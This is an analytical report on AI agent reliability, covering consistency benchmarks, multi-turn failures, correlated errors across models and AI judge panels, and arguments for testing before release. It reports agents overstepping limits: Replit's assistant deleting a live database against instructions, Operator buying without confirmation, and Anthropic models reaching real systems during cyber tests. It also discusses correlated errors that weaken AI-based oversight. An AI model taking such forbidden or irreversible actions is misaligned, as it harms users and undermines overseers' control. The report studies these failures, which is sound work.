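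Results varied more on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives outcome consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.84. The row that matches GPT-5.5's averages shows an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.60, so at least four tasks in ten had mixed results. Someone who gave GPT-5.5 one of those tasks only once could not have known whether the answer was typical.

An agent can get a high consistency score even when it is usually wrong. The least accurate agent on GAIA answered 12.9% of questions correctly and scored 0.84 for consistency, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79.2% correctly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 0.76 for consistency with an accuracy of 20.5%. It was consistent mostly because it kept failing the same tasks.

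The study found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. But the consistency measure also favours agents whose accuracy is very low or very high. An agent that is right 12.9% of the time scores at least about 0.55, even if its chance of success is the same on every task, while an agent that is right half the time can score 0. Some of the small models' consistency may therefore come from their low accuracy.

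### Similar actions in a different order

On the GAIA benchmark, agents scored between 0.71 and 0.90 for using the same types of action on each run, but only between 0.53 and 0.79 for taking them in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and attribute it to unstable planning.

The two scores are not directly comparable, though. If an agent searches twice and reads twice on one run, then searches four times and reads four times on the next, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. The order scores only 0.5, because four actions must be added to the shorter list to match the longer one. Some of the gap may reflect how long the agents worked rather than how they planned.

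The amount of work models did varied a lot, particularly on GAIA. Claude and Gemini models took many more actions on harder questions, and most models' costs were also less predictable on those questions. This could be a serious inconvenience for a company that pays for each call to a model.

Harder questions lowered every model's accuracy, but their effect on consistency differed between models. Some models became more consistent as the questions got harder, probably because they failed them every time. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence of compounding errors, because GAIA's longer questions need more complicated reasoning as well as more steps.

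### Technical faults and reworded requests

Most agents coped well with technical faults and changed data formats, and many lost no accuracy. One exception was an agent that lost 38% of its accuracy on GAIA when tools failed. The good scores are less reassuring than they look because only about 2% of calls failed after the built-in retries. The test also left out larger changes that companies make to their systems, such as moving to a new database version.

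Agents had more trouble with reworded requests. On GAIA, they kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 84%, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

Rabanser and colleagues offer a plausible reason why rewording hurt several models more on GAIA. An airline agent has a limited set of tools, so a slight misreading often still leads to the right action. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, and every later step builds on the wrong results.

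The size of the effect is uncertain. Scores are capped at 1, so lucky results with the reworded requests do not offset unlucky ones, and even an agent unaffected by wording would average slightly below 1. The published procedure removes very short rewordings but does not describe a check that the others kept the original meaning. If a rewording dropped a detail, any failure this caused would count against the agent.

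### Do agents know when they have failed?

Newer models generally gave confidence ratings closer to their real success rates, but they did not steadily get better at telling their successes from their failures. Google's models show this clearly on GAIA:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration (1 is best) | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
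| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Higher accuracy alone could explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash looks much better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's score almost exactly matched its accuracy. Its discrimination score was also close to chance, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers to check.

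Some agents did better. The most reliable agent on GAIA was right 68.5% of the time, with a discrimination score of 0.80 and a calibration score of 0.97, which accuracy alone cannot explain. OpenAI's models improved on both calibration and discrimination on τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.2 a discrimination score of 0.57, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

On τ-bench, however, most models' confidence was little or no help in deciding which cases to trust. An airline that sent the least confident cases to a person would have caught few more failures than if it had picked cases at random. The discrimination scores are also based on few failures. GPT-5.5, for example, failed only 16 runs, and several were repeats of the same task.

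### Wrong charges and refunds

Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that the most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges, refunds and credits, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exact arithmetic during a transaction. The AI judge also looked for unauthorised changes, missing identity checks, and exceptions agents made under pressure from customers.

Newer models broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke none in 36% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 broke none in 94%. But the average severity of GPT-5.5's violations was above the weight for a medium violation, so the judge must have rated at least one of them high. An airline that handled thousands of such conversations a day could not ignore a serious violation in one run out of 78.

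The judge was GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed, and the paper lists its reliance on an AI judge as a limitation. Having people systematically check GPT-4o's ratings would show how many of these violations were real.

### How far do the Princeton results reach?

The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, which cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. It also used just one scaffold for each, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. Products such as Claude Code and Codex use different software, and the same model might be more or less reliable in them. Tasks were limited to ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, so the results cannot show how an agent would behave over a working day.

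Mistakes in the test set-up affected earlier versions of the results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that some agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test, and that a missing piece of software made them fail every task with an Excel file. The researchers have fixed both problems, as well as a scoring error that gave every task with mixed results a 0 for consistency. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's summary of its first version, predates the scoring fix, so its consistency figures are too low.

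A test by Toloka suggests that an agent can be consistent and still fail many tasks. Toloka sells training data and evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in finding faults that its services could fix. It gave 18 models about 1,000 routine business tasks and ran each task five times. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that GPT-5.5 came first, succeeding on all five runs for 52% of tasks. On the most generous scoring, its result rose only to about 60%. If that scoring counts any task the model solved at least once, GPT-5.5 was inconsistent on about 8% of tasks and failed the other 40% every time, so running a task again would seldom help.

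Customer-service scores are not much higher than those in the Princeton study either. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page ranked GPT-5.1 first on the airline tasks of τ-bench's successor, with 80.0%. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, chose this benchmark to compare the services that host models, not to find the most capable model. The 80.0% score also covers more than the 26 checked tasks, so faulty tasks may account for part of the remaining 20%.

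### When information arrives piece by piece

People often start a conversation with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks from existing benchmarks, such as writing a Python function or a database query, and split each request into small pieces. In one version, the model received the whole request at once. In the other, a second model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

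One of the requests is a math problem about Jay, who needs 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user asks how long Jay needs and mentions the melting last. A model that answers too early might give three hours, then fail to rework the problem when the user mentions the melting.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole request at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. Every model got worse, from the small open Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and performance dropped even in conversations with only two user messages. The paper gives the average drop as 39% in its abstract and 35% in its opening chart, but a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%, so the exact size of the effect depends on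 how the researchers averaged it.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation repeatedly to test whether the models had become less able or less reliable. A model's best results fell only slightly, but the gap between its best and worst results grew much wider, so the models could usually still do the task but did it less dependably. They tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too soon, and then rely too heavily on it.

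The drop is more striking because the scoring favored split conversations. A split conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the model could make several attempts, but it had only one when it received the whole request at once. To check that splitting had not removed or distorted information, the researchers also tested a version that gave the model all the pieces in one message.

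Laban and colleagues used a simulated user that was unrealistic in ways that could have made the models do either better or worse. It always supplied everything the model needed and never wandered off the subject, so they think real conversations probably go worse. But a real user might notice a wrong assumption and correct it. The researchers also gave the models no warning that more information was coming. They inspected several hundred conversations and found that the simulation's mistakes put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%, far too few to explain the drop.

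All of these models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions or revising an early answer. A company can test a newer model by splitting its own customers' requests in the same way. If performance drops, the company could have the model restate the full request before acting, then measure whether that helps.

Very long conversations can go wrong in other ways. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became argumentative or declared its feelings for users during long exchanges, so Microsoft limited how long conversations could run. A limit like this is easy to apply to a chatbot but does not suit an agent whose job takes hundreds of steps.

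### What agents have done to real systems

In 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a customer's live database even though its instructions forbade this. The case shows that written instructions do not reliably prevent actions that may be irreversible. The assistant could not have deleted the database if it had lacked the technical access to do so. But one incident does not show how often such failures happen or whether the length of the task played any part.

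Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning. For example, rewording the instructions might have revealed that Replit's assistant did not always obey the ban. This is plausible, but they made the argument in hindsight and did not test the assistant. They make a similar case about OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser and made a purchase in 2025 without asking its user to confirm it. That failure is easy to test for once somebody has thought of it.

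Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported a more serious case, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models also ran without the safeguards that released products have.

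These incidents are poor evidence of how Claude treats other people's systems in ordinary use, because the test asked for an attack and misinformed the model about its surroundings. They are much better evidence about the testing, where one false assumption about the set-up turned an exercise into real intrusions. Rerunning a test repeats any mistake in its set-up, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. The number of transcripts in the headline also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since most of them presumably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar.

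## Do models from different companies fail in the same way?

Models from different companies fail on the same questions more often than they would by chance, and when two of them are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. The overlap is partial, and some of it comes from faulty tests. The size of the overlap matters to anyone who uses one model to check another or keeps a second supplier as a safeguard.

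### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models and up to ten options per question, two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

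Random choice is a low baseline for agreement. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would probably also pick the same wrong option more often than chance. The 60% figure also does not measure how often two models both get the same question wrong.

On the second leaderboard, two models from the same company matched on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On both leaderboards, more accurate models also matched more often on their errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and more accurate models may give those more often. Models from different companies can still share many of their errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer,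 which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result using chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). This measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates observed and chance agreement from the models' probabilities.

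The observed agreement on a question is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, then adding up the results. If one model gives 51% to A and 49% to B, and the other does the reverse, their agreement is about 0.5. Comparing only their top answers would give an agreement of 0.

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracy, if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always assign all their probability to one option. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

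Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, which means their mistakes were more alike.

Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that the newest models also share some failures. In families of four similar prompts where at least three of the 18 models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had landed on a random prompt. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. The models failed it in 78 of 108 runs, but failed the other three prompts in only 11 of 324 runs. A wrong answer key is unlikely, because the researchers had checked this family by hand and 30 runs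 reached the reference answer.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at decisions instead of test answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more correlated between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than the leaderboards', because seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs and the remaining part of a trade is not necessarily a mistake.

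### How many independent models is a group worth?

If N models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation is 0 when two models' failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. The average of N independent measurements has 1/N of the variance of a single measurement. If the measurements are correlated, their shared errors don't cancel, and the fraction rises to (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The effective number is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance.

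If ten models have an average correlation of 0.68, their effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. For a hundred such models it would be about 1.46, and no number of them could raise it above 1/0.68, or about 1.47.

The accuracy of a vote also depends on how the errors overlap, so it can't be read directly from the effective number. Suppose each of the ten models is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong on well under 1% of questions. But the correlation of 0.68 could also arise if all ten models got the same 7% or so of questions wrong and made a few other errors independently. A vote would then get all of those shared questions wrong.

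Ross and colleagues found a limit of this kind among their traders. Averaging over any number of models could reduce the variance of the leftover part of the trades only from 0.021 to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging two independent models. In a separate market simulation, they mixed copies of one model with traders who acted at random. The more copies there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. But when every copy read false commentary that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Each market used only one model, so this result shows the danger of shared information, not of similarity between different companies' models.

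Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with up to 20 different models. Each firm used a model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). With 20 models, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but the models also shared errors, so the 20 rejections were not independent assessments.

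### Are nine AI judges better than one?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For two datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other two, they chose the better of two explanations or the better of two chatbot answers. On the first dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges.

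| Task | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single judge | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing one judge from each family did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. The two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies.

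A panel can still help a team that does not know which judge is best, since finding out requires items with known answers. On the first dataset, the average judge was right about 68% of the time, so the panel was about 4 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average.

For the first three datasets, the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect a consistent difference in how models and people read a sentence. But on the 179 items in the first dataset where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

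Models used as judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company than the model being tested therefore removes only part of the bias.

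### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model in a group gets a question wrong, choosing among their answers can't produce a right one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 8%. The best single model answered 83.6% correctly, so even a perfect method for choosing among the 67 answers would have added only about 11 percentage points.

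The average correlation between pairs of models does not reveal this ceiling. Suppose models A, B and C each fail two of four questions, and each pair fails together on one of them, exactly as independent errors would. This can happen in two ways:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First way | A, B and C fail | A fails | B fails | C fails |
| Second way | A and B fail | A and C fail | B and C fail | Nobody fails |

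A perfect chooser would score 75% in the first case and 100% in the second. If models that fail together also give the same wrong answer, a majority vote would score 75% in the first case and 25% in the second. A buyer who sees only the pairwise correlations cannot distinguish these cases. For the maths problems, Chen fitted standard statistical models to the pairwise correlations. They predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on about 2% of questions, less than half the real figure.

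The format of a test also greatly affects how many failures models appear to share. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options and found almost none that every model missed. Without the options, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model missed. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will often be right by luck, so the second figure is a better guide to what the models know. However, five AI judges graded the written answers, and they may have shared some errors.

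Even on multiple-choice tests, models can all miss the same questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 3,076 medical questions, and all 12 missed the same 107 (3.5%). Twelve models guessing at random would all have missed the same question about 3% of the time. But these models each answered between 65% and 88% of the questions correctly, so something must have drawn them towards the same wrong answers, or the answer keys were wrong.

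### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong answer key can look exactly like a shared error, since the test marks down every model that gives the true answer.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models missed in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. Each had ten options. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong ones, the most popular would have drawn about 23% of the models. Its actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. On six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

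Bradley judged that most of the 160 questions had a single correct answer and that the key gave it, so this is not a reason to dismiss them all. Agreement on one option marked wrong is a good reason to check the key, but a popular misconception would produce the same pattern, so a person has to look at the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal similarly flagged medical questions for inspection when at least eight of the 12 models agreed on one answer that was not in the key.

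A question can also be unfair even when its answer key is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined the questions that nearly all of its 15 models missed. Some referred to a legal text that the prompt did not include, which is a fault in the test. Others depended on court rulings issued after the models' training data ended, a gap that a search tool might fill. In a third group, the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", but the models tended to choose a specific, plausible option instead, which is a weakness in the models that would also matter outside an exam.

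Researchers can avoid most errors in answer keys by using statements whose truth is beyond dispute. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses one dataset of simple claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The dataset has almost no labelling errors, yet the models' mistakes still had a correlation of 0.28, so wrong answer keys cannot explain all shared error.

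### Why do models share real errors?

Shared training data is a plausible cause of shared failures, since companies train on much of the same public text and their models may have the same gaps in knowledge. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that all 30 models it tested missed the same 4.2% of its questions, including one about the colour of the label on Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer. Every maths question was answered correctly by at least one model. This pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' theory that models struggle with facts that rarely appear in the training text.

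Two models may both be wrong because they lack a fact, but that doesn't explain why they choose the same wrong answer. Something else must lead them to it, such as a misconception in their training text or a similar way of guessing. Bradley removed the question from nine multiple-choice problems and asked GPT-4o to choose an answer from the options alone, 1,200 times per problem. It still strongly favoured particular options, so a model's preference for an answer can come partly from the wording of the options.

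Similar methods may also contribute to shared failures. Goel and colleagues found that the link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that using Mamba, a different architecture from the one most language models use, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. These findings are correlations. To separate the effects of data and methods, researchers would need to train models that differ in only one of them, which none of these studies did.

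Some questions may be hard for any system. Kohli calculated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors were related only because they found the same items difficult. On the first dataset, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and *Humanity's First Exam* showed that people and models struggle with different things. Kohli's result rules out difficulty for people as the main cause of the gap, but the main cause could still be difficulty for models.

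### What does a buyer gain from a second model?

A second model from another company catches some errors, but reducing each model's own error rate usually matters more than finding a different maker. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If both are 10% and the correlation is 0.36, both models accept 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Halving p₁ and p₂ to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

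Those two correlations come from tests of 15 open models that used simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity and judge whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Disagreement between two models' classifiers exposed about 40% of the errors made by the better one, which is useful but leaves most errors undetected.

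Voting helps even less when one model is clearly better than the rest. On the medical questions, a vote among all 12 models was right 88.0% of the time and cost ten times as much as the best single model, which was right 88.3% of the time. The best group of four reached 89.4% at about three times the price, but Nananukul and Kejriwal could identify that group only after seeing the results. Chen tried every group of three from 15 models on a hard test and found that voting was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

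Combinations work better when the models are about equally good and fail on different questions. Chen found that combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five from 38 models by how differently they wrote. To measure this, they compressed two models' responses to the same prompt, separately and together. Similar responses compress well together because they share patterns. Under majority vote, the most varied groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random groups of equal ability. The study compared these groups with other groups, so it does not show that a varied group beats the best single model.

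A buyer can find out how much a second model could improve accuracy by running both on a sample of its own cases with known answers. If the better model is right on 95% and both fail on 3%, even a perfect method of choosing between them could raise accuracy by only two percentage points. The real gain will probably be smaller, because whatever chooses between the answers has to recognise the right one. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to pick the best of 15 models for each question, it picked the same one every time.

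Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, each must have made a mistake. On the models' direct answers, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. The check cannot find cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

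Switching to another company's model can help much more when the problem is specific to one model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score was 8 points lower on questions with images than on text, while Claude Fable 5.1's was 46 points lower. A company that reads scanned forms could gain a lot by switching, but one that only processes text might notice little difference.

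Models from different companies also differ in how often they express doubt when they are wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that an AI judge examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates but ranked the companies in the same order. These signs of doubt could help a reviewer decide which answers to check, but only if they are less common in correct answers, and the researchers did not measure that.

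## Why test before release instead of waiting for better models or fixing faults later?

Testing before release is worth the effort when a failure would do serious damage, be irreversible, or take people a long time to notice. When errors do little damage and are easy to spot, a company may do better to release its product to a few users and correct it as it goes.

### The argument for testing first

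The argument for testing before release has five premises: models' failures recur, general benchmarks do not reveal them, users cannot easily spot them, some of the harm is irreversible, and testing finds enough failures to justify its cost.

A test can only prevent a failure that would otherwise happen again, so it matters whether failures recur. There is good evidence that they do on simple questions, where GPT-6.2 Astra kept failing the same dozen or so prompts. On long tasks, agents' results vary more from run to run, so testing may be better at measuring how often an agent fails than at finding a fault to repair.

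General benchmarks can miss unreliability because many report only one run per task. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating assessment in medical education. Several made no mistakes on the runs they completed but failed entirely on at least one other. Judged on one successful run, they would have ranked among the best. General benchmarks also don't cover a particular airline's refund policy, so repeating them would not reveal errors about it.

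Users have a similar problem, because they see only one answer when they ask a question once. New York City's government chatbot gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards body by members of the team behind the agent study. The contradiction appeared only when somebody compared the answers. The problem is smaller when errors are easy to notice, as when a programmer runs code and it fails.

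The premise about irreversible harm depends on some failures doing far more damage than others. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A company that releases its product and learns from the first hundred failures will therefore probably see mild ones, and may conclude that the product is safer than it is.

The premise that testing is worth its cost has the least direct support. Rabanser and colleagues point out that asking New York's chatbot the same question repeatedly would have revealed its contradictory answers. However, they chose their cases in hindsight and did not compare the cost of testing with the harm it would have prevented.

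### How much testing do its supporters want?

MLCommons makes the most modest version of the argument. It wants companies to define how a system should behave and measure how dependably it does so, because otherwise they cannot manage risk or cost. A company might accept some customer-service mistakes if each conversation becomes much cheaper, but it has to know how many. MLCommons lists five kinds of rule that need testing: doing the job properly, protecting data, product safety, preventing help with weapons or cyberattacks, and psychosocial limits. It develops benchmarks, so it stands to benefit from demand for them.

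Rabanser and colleagues go further and suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated trial to real work, much as aviation authorities certify equipment before it enters service. The minimum would rise with the agent's autonomy, and they consider an unpredictable 10% failure rate unacceptable in an agent that acts alone. The submission to the standards body adds that a chatbot handling payments should meet higher standards than an internal research assistant.

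The paper does not say what the minimum scores should be. The submission gives a figure only for critical infrastructure and similar uses, where it says autonomous agents will probably need between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. It would take about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, and about 300,000 to show the same for 99.999%. The tests would also have to be almost free of errors, and many popular benchmarks are not.

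Vadlapati (2026), in *AI Reliability Gap*, draws the strongest conclusion, that leading models are not yet reliable enough to act autonomously where lives or critical missions depend on them. Vadlapati, an independent researcher, bases the argument on earlier studies and focuses on healthcare and defence. Part of the argument is that multiple-choice tests overstate models' abilities. Models' scores on medical questions fell by more than 39 percentage points on average when they had to answer without options.

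The conclusion is a reasonable default, since whoever puts a system in charge of patients should have to show that it works, but it is less convincing when applied to every possible system. Poor results on general tests do not prove that a narrow system, with fixed tools and tight limits, would fail at one well-defined job, and only tests of that system could show whether it would.

### Will better models solve the problem?

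A company could skip much of the testing and wait if models became reliable quickly enough, but an influential early study suggested that progress might even make them less reliable. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. The models were tested on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers asked each kind of question in 15 wordings and estimated how hard people would find it.

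Larger models and those trained to follow instructions answered more questions correctly, and instruction training generally made models less sensitive to wording. But the gains came mostly on harder questions, and on almost every task the models still made mistakes on even the easiest ones. A user who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers correctly will not expect it to get 3,913 + 92 wrong. The newer models also avoided questions less often and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead, as Kalai and colleagues would expect from tests that reward guessing.

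"Less reliable" in the title means that users had more trouble predicting and catching errors, not that the models got fewer answers right. One exception to the pattern was GPT-4's almost perfect performance on science questions of low and medium difficulty. The study did not include models that reason at length or use tools, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Rabanser and colleagues studied later models, released over 24 months, and found that overall reliability improved slightly instead of declining, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, the airline test, but hardly at all on GAIA, where agents search the open web. Calibration and rule-following improved most. The researchers suspect that companies train for these qualities and not yet for consistency, but they could not confirm it.

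*Humanity's First Exam* shows much faster progress between versions of the same model:

| Model | Right at least once in four runs | Right on all four runs | Right on all 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |

In both cases, the share of families that the model failed to complete fell by about half. Claude improved partly because it could solve more prompts, and about 2 of its 24 points came from refusing fewer harmless questions. With four tries, GPT solved no more prompts than before, but it became more consistent on the prompts it could already solve. Its scores for four runs have error bars of up to two points, so the size of that change is uncertain.

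### Why do the two studies disagree?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, while the family score on *Humanity's First Exam* rises whenever a model gets more answers right. Suppose one version of a model always fails the same tenth of the prompts and the next always fails the same twentieth, with the failures scattered at random. The family score rises from about 66% to 81%, but outcome consistency is perfect for both versions. This effect could explain some of Claude's improvement, though not GPT's.

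How Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures also slows the trend. Whether an agent gets the same result each time counts for only a ninth of the overall score. Another two ninths measure how well it copes with technical faults and changed data formats, where most models already score close to the maximum and so have little room to improve.

The type of task probably matters too. Reliability improved fastest on single-step questions, more slowly on the airline tasks, and slowest on the open web, where an agent has the most freedom. But the studies tested different main models, and the Princeton results are older, so reliability on long tasks may have improved since.

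Even the fast gains did not appear at every reasoning setting. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra completed 80.9% of families and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 74.3%, though the error bars overlap, so this may not be a real decline.

### How long would a company have to wait?

The Princeton team doubts that agents will reach 100% reliability in three years, as a straight-line extension of the trend would suggest. It expects going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The team discusses this in its post on AI as Normal Technology, which was written about an earlier version of the study.

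The forecast of when failures will become rare depends heavily on the curve assumed. Suppose an agent's failure rate fell from 20% to 10% in two years. If it keeps falling in a straight line, it will reach zero in another two years. If it instead keeps halving every two years, it will take about 13 more years to reach 0.1%. If every new release halved it, as the two updates above roughly did for family scores, it would reach 0.1% within seven releases, but two updates on one benchmark are too few to establish such a trend.

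METR tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons at 80% success have followed a very similar trend to those at 50%, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. This is evidence against the idea that reliability is barely improving.

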